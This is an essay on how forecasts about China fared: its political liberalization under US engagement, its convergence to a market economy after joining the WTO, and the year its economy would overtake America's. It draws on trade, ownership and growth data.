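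Clinton's remark of January 1997 is hard to reconcile with Johnston's reading. Johnston takes it to be mainly about pressure from society, and he quotes Clinton as expecting the "spirit of liberty" to grow, which suggests a change in attitudes. The official transcript has "sphere of liberty", which suggests a shrinking area of state control. (The newsletter Taiwan Communiqué (1997) also printed "spirit", so the variant is older than Johnston's article.) Clinton was answering a reporter's question about dissidents in jail or exile, and he compared the coming change to the fall of the Berlin Wall, which was the end of a regime's control and not only a shift in opinion.

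In May 2001 George W. Bush directly linked engagement to democratization, although Johnston writes that Clinton's successors refrained from doing so. Bush named Mexico, Taiwan and South Korea as examples and hoped that a later president could add China to the list. His father had made an equally strong claim in a 1998 book that Thomas quotes, writing that once people have commercial incentives, the move to democracy "becomes inexorable".

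The defence that these officials didn't think political reform was certain doesn't show that they thought it unlikely. "There are no guarantees" is consistent with a forecast of 30% or of 95%. Clinton's 2004 memoir suggests that he was an optimist. By his own account, he came away from meeting China's leader in 1997 thinking that modern society would force China to become more open.

Clinton and Berger also said that change would need pressure inside China combined with outside support for human rights. A conditional forecast can't fail if its condition isn't met. But these officials were partly responsible for providing the outside support, and Johnston himself finds that they applied little pressure.

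Officials did forecast change in China's government as well as its society, but more vaguely and with less agreement than Campbell and Ratner describe. They predicted the direction of change, often confidently, but gave no date or measure. So far, the forecast about government has been wrong. Johnston, citing a large dataset on democracy, finds essentially no change in political and civil rights during engagement and considerable regression in some areas under Xi.

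### Where the chain held and where it broke

Trade did help make daily life more independent of the state. Clinton pointed out in 1999 that Chinese people had more freedom to choose where they worked, lived and travelled. But large private firms still needed the Party's goodwill.

The evidence on attitudes also favours the officials, though it is weaker than it looks. Johnston summarizes opinion studies that found that educated young city dwellers, people with experience of the outside world and employees of joint ventures tend to be more liberal and less nationalistic than other Chinese. But people who are already liberal may be more likely to go abroad or seek work at a joint venture, in which case contact did not make them liberal. A gap between groups also does not prove that the whole society has become more liberal. Johnston acknowledges that specialists disagree about how far attitudes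 have changed.

Some people did demand a greater say, but the results were not what Clinton expected. In his 2000 speech he described Shenyang, a city of failing state factories, where many people protested after the city could not pay a promised bonus. The local government then let some residents vote in local elections, although the Party still chose the candidates and decided who could vote. Clinton saw this as a first step toward democracy, but the local official he quoted said the aim was "to improve social control", which suggests the concession was meant to keep the Party in charge.

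In a radio address during the 2008 Beijing Olympics, reported by Fox News, Bush still predicted that young people who had freedom in one area of life would demand it in others. That December, Chinese intellectuals and activists published Charter 08, a manifesto calling for constitutional democracy. *Perhaps No One Lost China*, a 2018 Cato Unbound essay by the China analyst Jude Blanchette, lists the charter among the events that made the leadership fear a plot to overthrow it. Blanchette also thinks the Olympics fed a triumphant nationalism. Demands for freedom can make a ruling party more repressive, and officials who listed the benefits of trade said much less about that possibility.

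The forecast about the internet failed badly. Clinton treated Beijing's attempts at censorship as proof of how much the internet threatened the Party. By that reasoning, both censorship and its absence would support his forecast. Like Rowen, he seems to have imagined the state doing all the censoring itself, but internet companies do much of it. Blanchette says the Party turned the internet and mobile phones into tools "to surveil and manipulate".

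The weakest step in the argument was the expectation that the Party would give way. At a news conference with Clinton in October 1997, the Party's leader, Jiang Zemin, defended the Tiananmen crackdown, saying that China could not have carried out its reforms without political stability and that ideas of democracy and human rights are relative and depend on each country's situation. Clinton replied that on this issue Beijing's policy was "on the wrong side of history" (Clinton, 1997, *The President's News Conference with President Jiang Zemin of China*). Jiang thought political control made economic opening possible, whereas Clinton expected economic opening to weaken political control. Forecasts based on Jiang's view would have been more accurate.

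Berger also skipped this step when he cited Mexico, his favourite precedent. In October 2000 he said that membership of the North American Free Trade Agreement had eroded the economic base of one-party rule in Mexico, and that WTO membership could help do the same in China if outsiders supported the struggle for human rights. Mexican voters had just ended the ruling party's 71 years in power. But as PBS recounts, Mexico already had a strong opposition party and an independent commission to run its elections. China had neither, so even if trade weakened the Party's economic base, voters had no similar way to remove it.

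After 2012 the Party tightened its control. Blanchette describes how it took over government functions to an unprecedented degree and how think tanks, universities and newspapers lost the freedom to offer independent advice. At least six top leaders lost their posts over alleged plots against Xi. Blanchette takes the purges and the heavy spending on internal security as signs that the Party still fears losing power, but its leaders responded with repression rather than reform.

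Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton scholar who had advised Vice President Dick Cheney, argues in *Getting China Wrong* (2022) that Washington's main error was to underestimate the Party's "resilience, resourcefulness, and ruthlessness". Paul Heer, the US national intelligence officer for East Asia from 2007 to 2015, disputes this in "Engagement With China Has Not Failed", published in The National Interest. He can't recall a time when the government failed to understand the Party's determination to keep power. If Heer is right, presidents' optimistic public forecasts are a poor guide to what their own analysts believed.

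### Doubts at the time

Some people doubted the argument well before events went against it. In *On Freedom, Prosperity, and China*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Brick (1993) looked at the six Asian countries whose income per person had grown fastest over thirty years and found that power had not passed to a competitive challenger in any of them. This was a useful but small base rate, and Taiwan's change of ruling party in 2000 showed that the pattern was not a fixed rule. Taiwan Communiqué reported that two days after Clinton's Berlin Wall remark, a *New York Times* editorial warned that it would be a mistake to base a passive policy on such optimism.

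Robert Kapp, the most precise of the doubters, headed the US-China Business Council, which was lobbying for permanent normal trade relations. In April 2000 he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the trade law "is not going to create a multi-party electoral democracy in Beijing" and would neither bring judicial review nor free prisoners. Predicting democracy would have helped his case, so his testimony is more credible than the same words from an opponent of trade. But he was describing only the limits of the law, and did not predict that China would stay a one-party state.

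Mann's 2007 scenario of a rich and undemocratic China drew on his years as a reporter there in the 1980s. He thought the Party had rejected reform from within in 1989, when it removed its leader, Zhao Ziyang, who had wanted to separate the Party from the government. Mann saw no reason China had to open up just because Taiwan and South Korea had. His argument was unpopular, and after the book appeared, a China specialist who had talked with him perhaps fifty times crossed the street to avoid him.

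Some people who knew China from the inside also expected trade to open its politics. Clinton quoted Ren Wanding, a dissident jailed in the 1970s and again in the 1990s, who welcomed the WTO deal with the words "Now it is light." Martin Lee, who led Hong Kong's Democratic Party, wrote that rejecting the deal would set back hopes of political and legal reform. Blanchette writes that many Chinese officials and intellectuals also saw a path to reform before the Party silenced them. All of them had good reason to want the forecast to be true, and supporting trade may have seemed their best chance of making it come true.

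### China without engagement, or without Xi

Even if the forecast was wrong, engagement may have been the best policy available. Many critics imply that without it the United States would have started to compete with or contain China two decades earlier and would now be safer. Johnston asks them to consider a China that is still ruled by the Party but has less contact with other countries, is shut out of world markets and is heavily armed. That China might have put more pressure on Taiwan and helped North Korea and Iran with their nuclear programmes. He doesn't claim that this outcome was more likely, only that critics haven't shown that theirs was.

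Both alternatives assume that Washington could have isolated China, which it probably could not have done alone. Clinton pointed out in 2000 that Congress was voting only on whether Americans would share the benefits of China's WTO membership, not on whether China would join. Companies from Europe and the rest of Asia would have traded with China anyway. More realistically, China would have sold less to Americans and grown more slowly. Nothing suggests that the Party would then have been more democratic, or necessarily much weaker.

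Friedberg favours a middle course, in which the United States and its allies would have used their leverage more forcefully to change China's domestic politics and slow the growth of its power. The closest test came early in Clinton's presidency, when he tied trade benefits to human rights. According to Johnston, human rights did not improve. This is weak evidence, since Beijing may have guessed that Washington would not carry out the threat. Heer objects that Friedberg's middle course is hard to distinguish from containment.

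Abandoning engagement would also have had drawbacks. In 1997 Clinton said engagement would draw China into international arrangements on security, trade, arms control, terrorism and crime, the environment, and human rights. Johnston judges that by 2019 China had become more supportive of international rules in all of these areas except human rights. Clinton's forecast of how China would behave abroad was therefore much more accurate than any forecast about its politics. But Johnston's comparison can't show how much of the change was due to engagement, and Clinton's list left out the law of the sea, where China's record is poor.

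Friedberg calls engagement "a gamble rather than a blunder" and does not blame those who made the original bet. A sensible bet can lose, but the people who made it have to acknowledge the loss at some point. Heer says that engagement "just hasn't succeeded yet", and without a deadline he could say that indefinitely.

In the other counterfactual, Blanchette imagines that Li Keqiang, later the premier, had beaten Xi in the 2007 contest for the succession. He finds it quite conceivable that China would then have taken a different path, though not a democratic or liberal one. One contributor to the ChinaFile discussion makes the same point about Li and another leader, Wang Yang. If one contest could matter this much, the outcome was not inevitable in either direction, and a sound forecast in 2000 would have given real weight to both.

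Blanchette's own chronology suggests limits on how much a different leader could have changed. He dates the Party's turn to the mid-2000s, before Xi took over, and attributes it partly to popular uprisings in other authoritarian states and to the global financial crisis. Li would have faced the same fears within the Party and worked with many of the same colleagues. Friedberg goes further and says that Xi has pursued his predecessors' aims more boldly. Li might well have left more room for lawyers, journalists and private business, but the Party would still have been in sole charge, far from the democracy that Bush predicted in 2001.

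## The expectation that WTO membership would make China a market economy

The convergence thesis was the forecast that the commitments China made on joining the WTO would turn it into a Western-style market economy. This economic forecast is easier to test than the political hopes attached to WTO entry, because China accepted a long list of written commitments with deadlines and economists have measured much of what followed.

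The thesis has four steps. Binding commitments would cut tariffs and open closed industries. Foreign competition would then shrink China's state-owned firms. Private firms would grow in their place, and better courts would protect them. Finally, the state would stop directing industry.

Around 2000 the Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, argued in a policy brief that such reforms might last because Chinese leaders were ready to put on the "golden handcuffs" of WTO membership, which would limit what they could do later. But the institute also called the reformers in charge "a very thin crowd" and the consensus behind them tenuous, though growing stronger.

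According to *How the WTO Changed China* (Tan 2021), Jiang Zemin and his premier, Zhu Rongji, also thought membership would force through reforms at home. State media predicted that it would expose inefficient state firms to competition and help create impartial courts. Some Western economists disagreed. *China Can Wait* (Scott 1999) argued that China's state-controlled economy was protectionist and not ready for membership, and that the deal to admit it would harm workers in both China and the United States.

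### The promises China kept

Tan writes that China accepted stricter terms than any other new member before or since. By the Chinese government's count, its average tariff fell from 15.3% in 2001 to 9.8% in 2010. After entry, all firms had the right to trade abroad, which had been limited to state firms and foreign firms in special economic zones. Officials reviewed more than 21,000 technical standards, abolished about 1,400 and revised over 9,000. In a 2003 survey, about 70% of American firms in China said the reforms had improved business conditions to a great or very great extent. Tan concludes that China met most of the terms within a few years, so the first step of the thesis largely held.

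The central government did most of this work. Provinces and cities escaped direct WTO scrutiny, and many responded to foreign competition by intervening more. Anhui province copied South Korea's use of state support to build up car exporters. Shandong gave its shipbuilders more cheap credit and subsidies. In 2003 the prefecture of Yanbian cut off the electricity and dismantled the machines of cement makers it judged too small or inefficient.

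### The trade forecast and the China shock

The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Assessment of the Economic Effects on the United States of China's Accession* (1999) contains the most precise predictions of the debate. The commission used a general equilibrium model, which simulates how households and firms in many countries respond when prices change. Its staff compared the actual economy of 1998 with a simulated 1998 in which China had already made the tariff cuts it offered in April 1999. The report's static estimates count only the gain from moving existing workers and capital to more productive uses, while its other estimates add the effects of higher productivity and investment.

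| Effect of the tariff cuts | Static estimate | With growth effects |
|---|---|---|
| US exports to China | +$2.4 billion (9.0%) | +$2.7 billion (10.1%) |
| US imports from China | +$3.4 billion (5.2%) | +$4.4 billion (6.9%) |
| US GDP | +$0.3 billion | +$1.7 billion |
| China's GDP | +0.9% | +4.1% |

US imports from China rose from $102 billion in 2001 to $321 billion in 2007, according to the Census Bureau, an increase about fifty times the commission's largest estimate. But that estimate covered only the effect of the tariff cuts, and the commission warned that its result "cannot be viewed as a projection into the future". Imports from China had also grown by about 21% a year in the 1990s, before China joined. They grew at about the same rate from 2001 to 2007, so the totals can't show how much of the increase came from WTO membership.

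A better criticism is that the model left out important factors. The commission lacked data on most of China's non-tariff barriers, such as import licences and quotas. When it added estimates of these barriers for just 25 products to a simulated 50% tariff cut, the gain to US GDP roughly doubled. It also reasoned, correctly, that the United States would not have to change its own tariffs. But Congress could previously have raised tariffs on Chinese goods steeply in any year by refusing to renew China's trade benefits. In *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2016), the economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found that once this threat was gone, the American industries where tariffs would have risen most saw larger increases in Chinese imports and steeper job losses.

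The model also assumed that workers could move freely between industries. It predicted that US wages would change by less than 0.05%, and that output would fall by 1.2% in clothing and 1.9% in footwear and leather. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson studied what happened to workers by dividing the United States into 722 local labour markets and using each one's mix of industries to measure its exposure to Chinese imports. They used Chinese sales to other rich countries to separate China's growing ability to export from changes in American demand. More exposed places had higher unemployment and fewer people in the workforce. Chinese imports explained about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007.

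Economists call this the China shock. In a 2016 paper with Daron Acemoglu and Brendan Price, the same three economists estimated that it led to the loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011, including jobs at suppliers and in local businesses. These estimates cover the growth in imports from China generally, some of which would have happened without WTO entry. Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019), using a model in which workers change jobs and places slowly, found a smaller loss of about 0.55 million manufacturing jobs and a small overall gain for the country. The commission expected clothing workers to suffer, but its model treated the United States as a single region, so it could not predict lasting unemployment in particular towns.

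Its forecast for clothing imports was more accurate. It predicted that ending quotas in 2005 would raise China's share of US clothing imports by about 18 percentage points, to over 30% by 2010, and the actual share was close to 40%. American exports to China also grew, from $19 billion in 2001 to about $143 billion in 2024. After the two countries raised tariffs on each other, those exports fell to $106.3 billion in 2025, according to a US government report cited in IANS's *US report casts China as systemic rival, not just trade challenge* (2026).

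### How far state firms retreated

The best evidence for the second and third steps comes from the economist Nicholas Lardy. *The Changing Role of the Private Sector in China* (Lardy 2016) counts a company as state-controlled if the state is its sole, majority or dominant owner. By that definition, the state's role in the economy shrank dramatically.

| Share held by state firms | Earlier | Later |
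|---|---|---|
| Industrial output | almost 80% (1980) | 25% (2011) |
| Exports | about 67% (mid-1990s) | 11% (2013) |
| Outstanding bank loans | 60% (mid-1990s) | 30% (2012) |
| Urban jobs | just over 25% (1999) | 12.5% (2011) |

The state kept a large role in some industries. In 2014, state firms made 8% of the investment in manufacturing but 45% in mining and 66% in utilities. The state also dominated investment in transport, and private firms faced severe restrictions in finance and telecommunications.

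WTO membership can't explain all of this, because much of it happened before December 2001. Lardy attributes the rise of private firms mainly to their higher profits, which they reinvested, to banks lending on more commercial terms, and to domestic policy changes such as the 1993 Company Law. Zhu's reforms of state firms in the late 1990s also came before membership. The effect of membership is easier to see in exports. Private Chinese firms exported almost nothing in the 1990s, but after they gained the right to trade, their share of exports reached 39% by 2013.

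Foreign competition may well have helped, but not for long. Tan finds that the state's share of jobs halved between 2001 and 2008 and then stopped falling.

### Lardy's two books

Late in 2013 the Party promised to let markets play a "decisive" role in the economy. In *Markets over Mao*, Lardy (2014) predicted that markets would drive China's future growth, as they had driven its past growth. Private firms would provide most of the growth and all of the new jobs, and contribute most to China's rising role in world trade. In *The State of China's Economic Miracle*, Tsai (2015) praised the book's methodical use of more than three decades of data. But much of that data ended in 2011 or 2012, too early to reflect Xi's policies.

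Five years later Lardy published *The State Strikes Back*, subtitled *The End of Economic Reform in China?* In *Nicholas R. Lardy's The State Strikes Back* (Pomeranz, Ang and colleagues, 2019), Yuen Yuen Ang contrasts its argument with the optimism of the earlier book. Lardy now thought that the state's return was the largest obstacle to growth. In 2016 the share of investment made by private firms fell for the first time. The book also mentions that the state illegally seized private assets, which is evidence against the prediction that courts would protect private owners. Lardy told the South China Morning Post that managers of state firms seemed to be "asset maximisers", borrowing to expand even when the returns did not cover the cost (*China puts economy at risk by spurning market-oriented reforms it once promoted*).

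Batson (2018), in *Nick Lardy on the crowding-out of private investment*, quotes Lardy's most striking figures, which were about credit. Private firms' share of new bank loans to companies fell from 57% in 2013 to 19% in 2015, while state firms' share rose from 35% to 69%. Shares of new lending can swing widely from year to year. Batson (2019), in *A preview of Nick Lardy’s new book The State Strikes Back*, also looked at all outstanding loans to companies, of which the private share was roughly 38% in 2013, 32% in 2016 and 38% again in September 2018. He suggested that the change might have been "more cyclical than structural", with lending to private firms recovering along with the economy.

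The private share also rises and falls in later data. The economists Tianlei Huang and Nicolas Véron track China's 100 largest listed companies by market value. In *Advance of the private sector among China's largest companies under Xi Jinping*, they report that the private share grew from a very low level in 2010 to a significant one by the early 2020s, mostly under Xi. It peaked in mid-2021 and had fallen to 42.8% by the end of 2022, according to Caixin's *Chart of the Day* (2023). Huang and Véron found that it was below 40% by mid-2023. By mid-2026 it had recovered to 41%, according to the Peterson Institute for International Economics (2026), the new name of the think tank that had written of golden handcuffs. Of the 100 companies on the mid-2026 list, 27 had never been on it before.

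These figures are an imperfect measure of the private sector's size. Huang and Véron count a company as private only if the state owns less than 10% of it, and market values change with share prices as well as business size. Trade figures are more favourable to Lardy's 2014 forecast. Private firms accounted for 57.3% of China's foreign trade in 2025, according to *Private economy* from CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster with a reason to reassure investors. Lardy was right about trade in 2014 but too optimistic about investment, and by 2026 the evidence didn't fit the title of either book very well.

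### Why the state kept directing industry

The fourth step failed, and it began to fail before Xi took power. Tan dates the start of the failure to the mid-2000s and traces it partly to China's success in meeting its WTO commitments. While the deadlines were approaching, ministries that favoured reform could cite them against opponents. Once China had met them, the reformers lost their best argument, and agencies that ran industrial policy gained influence.

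Other changes also worked against market reform. Zhu had halved the central bureaucracy in 1998 and cut the number of ministries from 40 to 29. His successor, Wen Jiabao, reportedly planned to abolish as many as seven more in 2003 but managed only one. In 2006 world trade talks broke down, so reformers had no new set of commitments to use. That year's Five-Year Plan stressed domestic innovation and less reliance on foreign technology. After the 2008 financial crisis the government spent $580 billion on a stimulus, largely through state firms and local governments. State firms' assets rose from over 12 trillion yuan in 2008 to more than 25 trillion in 2012.

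The "golden handcuffs" therefore worked as a list of tasks, not as the permanent limit on government action that the convergence thesis depended on.

Forecasters who tracked ownership could easily have missed how much influence the state kept over private firms. Milhaupt and Zheng (2014) argue in *Beyond Ownership* that the Chinese state has less control over state firms than their ownership suggests and more control over private ones. Party branches inside private firms are one means of influence. Kenneth Pomeranz, writing in the same roundtable as Ang, reports that 53% of private firms had a branch by the end of 2014, up from 16% in 2008. He adds that nobody knows how much the branches affect business decisions, though they do seem to affect patenting. The private share of the economy can therefore grow without an equal loss of Party influence.

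Subsidies are hard to measure because many are cheap loans, cheap land or tax breaks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in 2022 that China spent at least 1.7% of GDP on industrial policy in 2019, compared with about 0.4% in the United States. In 2025 economists at the International Monetary Fund, using a different method, put the cost at about 4% of GDP a year. Both estimates are far from the state withdrawal that the thesis predicted.

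Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* reaches a similar conclusion a decade after the government launched Made in China 2025, its plan to lead in advanced manufacturing. It finds that industrial policy now touches almost every major sector and its suppliers. The US Chamber of Commerce, many of whose members compete with Chinese firms, published the study, but the trend it describes matches Tan's account.

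### Rules written for other economies

China's record in WTO disputes looks good at first. *The “China, Inc.” Challenge to Global Trade Governance* (Wu 2016) counts 44 cases between 2006 and 2015 in which China was the complainant or the respondent, over a quarter of the WTO's caseload. When China lost, as it did over its limits on exports of raw materials and rare earths, it usually changed its laws or regulations. No country formally complained that China had failed to carry out a ruling until January 2014, when the United States challenged China's duties on American electrical steel. China also won cases, including two against the United States in 2014.

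Wu, a Harvard law professor, thinks this record is misleading because countries mostly bring the cases that the rules can settle. The rules work well for practices familiar from other economies, such as export limits, but badly for an economy in which the Party, a separate organization from the government, links firms, banks and ministries.

When a state-controlled steel company sells cheap steel to a private pipe maker, the low price may be a subsidy if the steel company counts as a "public body", and other countries can then put a special duty on the pipes. Otherwise the price is treated as an ordinary one. In 2011 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that majority state ownership was not enough to make a company a public body. A complainant must show that the company exercises government authority, and the evidence may lie in informal ties to the Party that outsiders cannot document. Wu asks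 whether such ties should count at all, since company directors in Western countries also know politicians.

Some other practices fall outside the WTO's authority because rich countries chose to leave those subjects out of the treaties. Judges cannot add them, and new treaties need China's agreement.

China's accession agreement let other members apply special rules to Chinese goods for a limited time. Until December 2013, twelve years after entry, they could easily limit sudden surges of Chinese imports. Until the end of 2016, they could treat China as a non-market economy unless it proved otherwise, which made it easier to impose duties on goods that they judged too cheap. The 2016 deadline was the closest the agreement came to setting a date for China to become a market economy, but the clause was due to expire whether or not China had changed. China challenged the European Union's continued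 use of non-market methods, then suspended the case in 2019 before the judges had published a ruling.

Scholars disagree about whether anyone could have foreseen the difficulty. Wu says that negotiators did not anticipate today's Chinese economy, parts of which did not exist in 2001. In a companion chapter, Wu (2016) explains that WTO rules already allowed for several kinds of economy and that negotiators thought these rules sufficient for China. Gao (2021), in *WTO Reform and China*, replies that most of the problems with China are not new. An article in the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, traces the misunderstanding to 1992, when the Party declared China a "socialist market economy". Many outsiders took this as a surrender to capitalism, but the Party meant to keep political control and ownership of key industries while tolerating markets elsewhere.

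The trade commission's 1999 study supports Gao. It warned repeatedly that American gains would depend on how China carried out its industrial policies and on whether state firms behaved commercially. It also noted that the WTO had done little to enforce its rules on state trading companies. Nobody could have described the system of 2016 in detail, but the study identified the risk before China joined.

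Wu himself forecast that governments would probably work around the WTO and that its rules would matter less. He gave no date or probability, but events have since matched his forecast. Washington began imposing tariffs on China outside the WTO system in 2018, and it has blocked new judges, leaving the appeals body unable to hear cases since December 2019. Washington's complaints about the judges were only partly about China.

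### Was American support a mistake?

In January 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) told Congress that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry on terms that failed to secure a market-oriented trade regime. The Japan Times' *Trump administration says U.S. mistakenly backed China WTO accession 2001* (2018) noted that the administration was then preparing to clamp down on Chinese trade, a policy this conclusion supported. But the view persisted under President Biden, whose trade representative, Katherine Tai, said that China still had a "state-directed, non-market approach" after 23 years of membership (USTR, 2025). USTR's latest assessment, the *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026), still lists industrial plans, state-owned enterprises, technology transfer and subsidies among its concerns.

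USTR also calls China's compliance poor, but it attributes the "vast majority of the harm" to China's state-led economy rather than to breaches of WTO rules, in a report summarized in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*. This is close to Wu's diagnosis and undermines the idea that stricter enforcement would have brought convergence. USTR's complaint in 2019 was partly that China had not done what other members expected, according to FreightWaves' *USTR faults China for continued WTO obligation shortfalls*. Judges could not enforce expectations that negotiators had left out of the agreement.

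Tan thinks the new consensus is as oversimplified as the old hopes. China met most of its commitments, and membership strengthened reformers for several years. Others defend China's entry because it brought cheaper goods for Americans, larger export markets and faster growth in China. The China shock doesn't cancel those gains, but they went mostly to people other than the workers who lost their jobs. Better terms might have helped, but China had already accepted stricter ones than any other new member, and whether its entry was an "error" depends on how much more it would have conceded.

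Tan's account also implies a forecast that outside pressure can restart market reform if it is continuous and comes with engagement. This forecast remains untested, because China has made no new commitments on the scale of those it made in 2001. Washington has applied a great deal of pressure since 2018, and the state's role in industry has grown, but unilateral tariffs are different from commitments that Chinese reformers have helped to negotiate and can use against their rivals in Beijing.

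## Growth forecasts: when China would slow and when it would overtake the United States

China's leaders continued to direct industry, and the economy kept growing anyway. The growth forecast that drew the most attention was the year China's economy would overtake that of the United States.

Forecasters have mostly used one of two simple methods. Some extend recent growth, or model how a poor country catches up with rich ones. Others assume that China's growth will fall back toward the world average, because countries rarely grow very fast for long.

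### The catch-up model

The best-known catch-up forecast is *Dreaming With BRICs* (Wilson and Purushothaman 2003), a paper from the investment bank Goldman Sachs about Brazil, Russia, India and China. It forecast that China would pass the United States in 2041, or by 2039 in another passage. Its model adds up growth in the workforce, in capital such as factories and roads, and in productivity. Productivity grows fastest in countries far behind the leaders because they can copy existing technology, so growth slows as the gap closes.

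They also assumed that currencies gain value as productivity rises, and this appreciation accounted for about a third of the four countries' projected gains in dollar GDP. They warned that simply extending a trend "gives silly answers", since China's economy would be 25 times as large as America's by 2050 if it kept growing at 8% a year.

| Years | Yearly growth projected in 2003 | Official growth |
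|---|---|---|
| 2001–2005 | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| 2006–2010 | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| 2011–2015 | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| 2016–2020 | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| 2021–2025 | 4.6% | 5.4% |

China grew faster than the paper projected in every period, and it passed Japan in 2010, five years early. The paper also said the yuan could double in value within ten years if Beijing let it float freely, but it rose by only about a third against the dollar, so the two errors partly cancelled out.

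### How the date moved

As China boomed, forecasters brought forward the date when they expected it to overtake the United States. Goldman Sachs (2005) noted that all four BRIC countries had grown faster than it had projected. Later that decade, according to the NZ Herald, the bank moved its forecast date from the early 2040s to about 2025.

In late 2010, The Economist guessed that China's economy would overtake America's in 2018. According to the blog MishTalk, it assumed that growth would average 7.75% a year in China and 2.5% in America, that inflation would average 4% and 1.5%, and that the yuan would rise 3% a year against the dollar. These assumptions imply that China's economy would grow by about 15% a year in dollars and America's by 4%. Even if China's growth slowed to 5%, the magazine expected it to overtake America by 2021.

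The growth assumption was nearly right, since official growth averaged about 7.5% from 2011 to 2018. But Chinese prices rose more slowly than the magazine assumed, and a dollar bought about 6.6 yuan in 2018, the same as in late 2010. If the yuan had gained 3% a year, a dollar would have bought about 5.2 yuan. In 2018 China's economy was only about two-thirds the size of America's.

During the pandemic, forecasters again predicted an early overtaking, because China's economy at first suffered much less than the American one. Fortune (2021) reported that the Japanese bank Nomura saw a "high likelihood" that China would take first place in 2026. If that meant 80%, the forecast has a squared error of 0.64. In September 2021, Fortune wrote that an overwhelming majority of economists expected China to overtake the United States by the early 2030s.

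Forecasters then pushed back the dates when they expected China to overtake the United States. Ji, in the South China Morning Post, reported Goldman's revision, UnHerd (2022) reported one by the Japan Center for Economic Research, a Tokyo think tank, and the financial site FXStreet (2024) reported a third. The largest change came from Cebr, a London consultancy. The World Economic Forum (2021) covered Cebr's pandemic forecast, and Cebr's later forecasts come from its annual *World Economic League Table*.

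| Forecaster | Earlier date | Revised date |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | about 2025 (forecast in 2011) | about 2035 (in 2022) |
| Japan Center for Economic Research | 2033 (in 2021) | not by 2035 (in 2022) |
| Forecast on FXStreet | 2032 (in 2022) | 2042 (in 2024) |
| Cebr | 2028 (in 2020) | by 2045 (in 2025) |

UnHerd attributes the Tokyo revision largely to the failure of China's "zero Covid" lockdowns, but also cites problems such as property debt, US limits on chip exports and a shrinking workforce. China's ageing was already visible when the early dates appeared. Forecasters seem to have given too much weight to the latest few years, both when they were optimistic about China's growth and when they were pessimistic.

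Forecasts that China will overtake the United States have precedents. In *Pundits are not prophets*, the Peking University economist Zhang recalls that in the 1960s Paul Samuelson predicted in his famous textbook that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States between 1984 and 1997. The 1980 edition moved this to between 2002 and 2012, and later editions dropped the forecast without explanation. Zhang also counts at least 35 books that predicted Japan would take first place.

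### China is already ahead by one measure

All these dates compare the two economies at market exchange rates. Rowen's income figures are in international dollars, which are based on purchasing power parity (PPP) and adjust for China's lower prices. Using International Monetary Fund data for 2026, Statistics Times (2026) puts the American economy $11.2 trillion ahead at market rates and the Chinese economy 11.7 trillion international dollars ahead at PPP.

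Western forecasters did rather well at predicting when China's economy would overtake America's at purchasing power parity (PPP). In 2012 the OECD predicted that this would happen as early as 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. economy will fall behind China and even India, OECD predicts* (2012). IMF data cited by Cebr (2023) put the actual date at 2017. That date is uncertain because PPP estimates depend on occasional surveys of prices. In April 2014 a new survey raised the estimated size of China's economy so much that it seemed likely to take the lead that year, as ChinaFile's *Will China’s Economy Be #1 by Dec. 31?* (2014) reported.

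PPP is better for comparing how much people produce and consume, while market rates show what a country can buy abroad. Both measures have critics. Pettis (2014), in *Do We Understand the Math Behind the PPP Calculations?*, argues that hardly any economist takes PPP figures very seriously because the method has so many problems. DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* (2026) objects to market rates because a currency can move by 10% in a year, and nobody thinks an economy has shrunk by a tenth when that happens.

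### What one percentage point does to the date

The IMF's April 2026 forecast, as reported by NewsX, gives America a GDP of $39.03 trillion in 2031 and China $27.50 trillion. If the two economies then grow at steady rates in dollars, *c* for China and *u* for America, the number of years until China catches up is

ln(39.03 / 27.50) ÷ ln((1 + *c*) / (1 + *u*))

Suppose that America's economy grows by 4% a year, about half of it inflation:

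| China's yearly growth in dollars after 2031 | Years to catch up | First year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 12.3 | 2044 |
| 6% | 18.4 | 2050 |
| 5% | 36.6 | 2068 |
| 4% | never | never |

If China's GDP is growing at 6% a year in dollar terms, one extra percentage point of growth brings the date it overtakes the United States forward by six years, and one point less delays it by eighteen. A change of that size can come from real growth, Chinese inflation or the exchange rate, and forecasters often revise their estimates by nearly as much. Goldman Sachs, for example, raised its forecast of China's growth in 2027 from 4.0% to 4.7% in a single revision. Forecasts of the ratio between the two economies in a given year are much steadier than forecasts of the year in which China overtakes.

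The IMF's figures for 2026 to 2031 imply growth of about 5.7% a year for China and 3.8% for America. If those rates continued, China would overtake America in 2051. A November 2026 report by the think tank Brics+ Thinking puts the date at 2044, according to Geo News' *Emerging markets will overtake developed economies by 2034, says report* (2026). Its co-author Jim O'Neill coined the BRICs acronym at Goldman Sachs. The forecast also assumes that currencies strengthen as countries grow richer, the assumption that misled The Economist. Cebr forecasts 2045, earlier than it did a year before, mainly because it has lowered its view of America's prospects. Capital Economics, a London consultancy, does not expect China to overtake America at all.

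### Regression to the mean

In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), Pritchett and Summers argued that economists mistakenly treated fast growth as a permanent feature of a country. They compared the growth of 142 countries in the 1990s and the 2000s. A country that grew one percentage point faster than another in the 1990s grew, on average, only about 0.2 points faster in the 2000s. Growth in the 1990s explained 6% of the differences in growth between countries in the 2000s.

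China's GDP per person had been growing by 9.7% a year. The simplest version of their regression predicts the next decade's growth as

2.3% + 0.205 × 9.7% ≈ 4.3%

A fuller version of the model, which allows poorer countries to grow faster, forecast Chinese growth of 5.0% a year for 2013 to 2023 and 3.3% for the decade after. China's GDP in 2033 would then be about $21 trillion, compared with $60 trillion if the old pace continued. The Nobel laureate Robert Fogel had predicted $123 trillion by 2040.

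They tested two reasons for expecting China to be different. One was its size, but in their data growth persisted less in large countries than in small ones. The other was that booms might last longer than slumps. Booms do last longer, but allowing for this still gave a growth forecast of about 5%.

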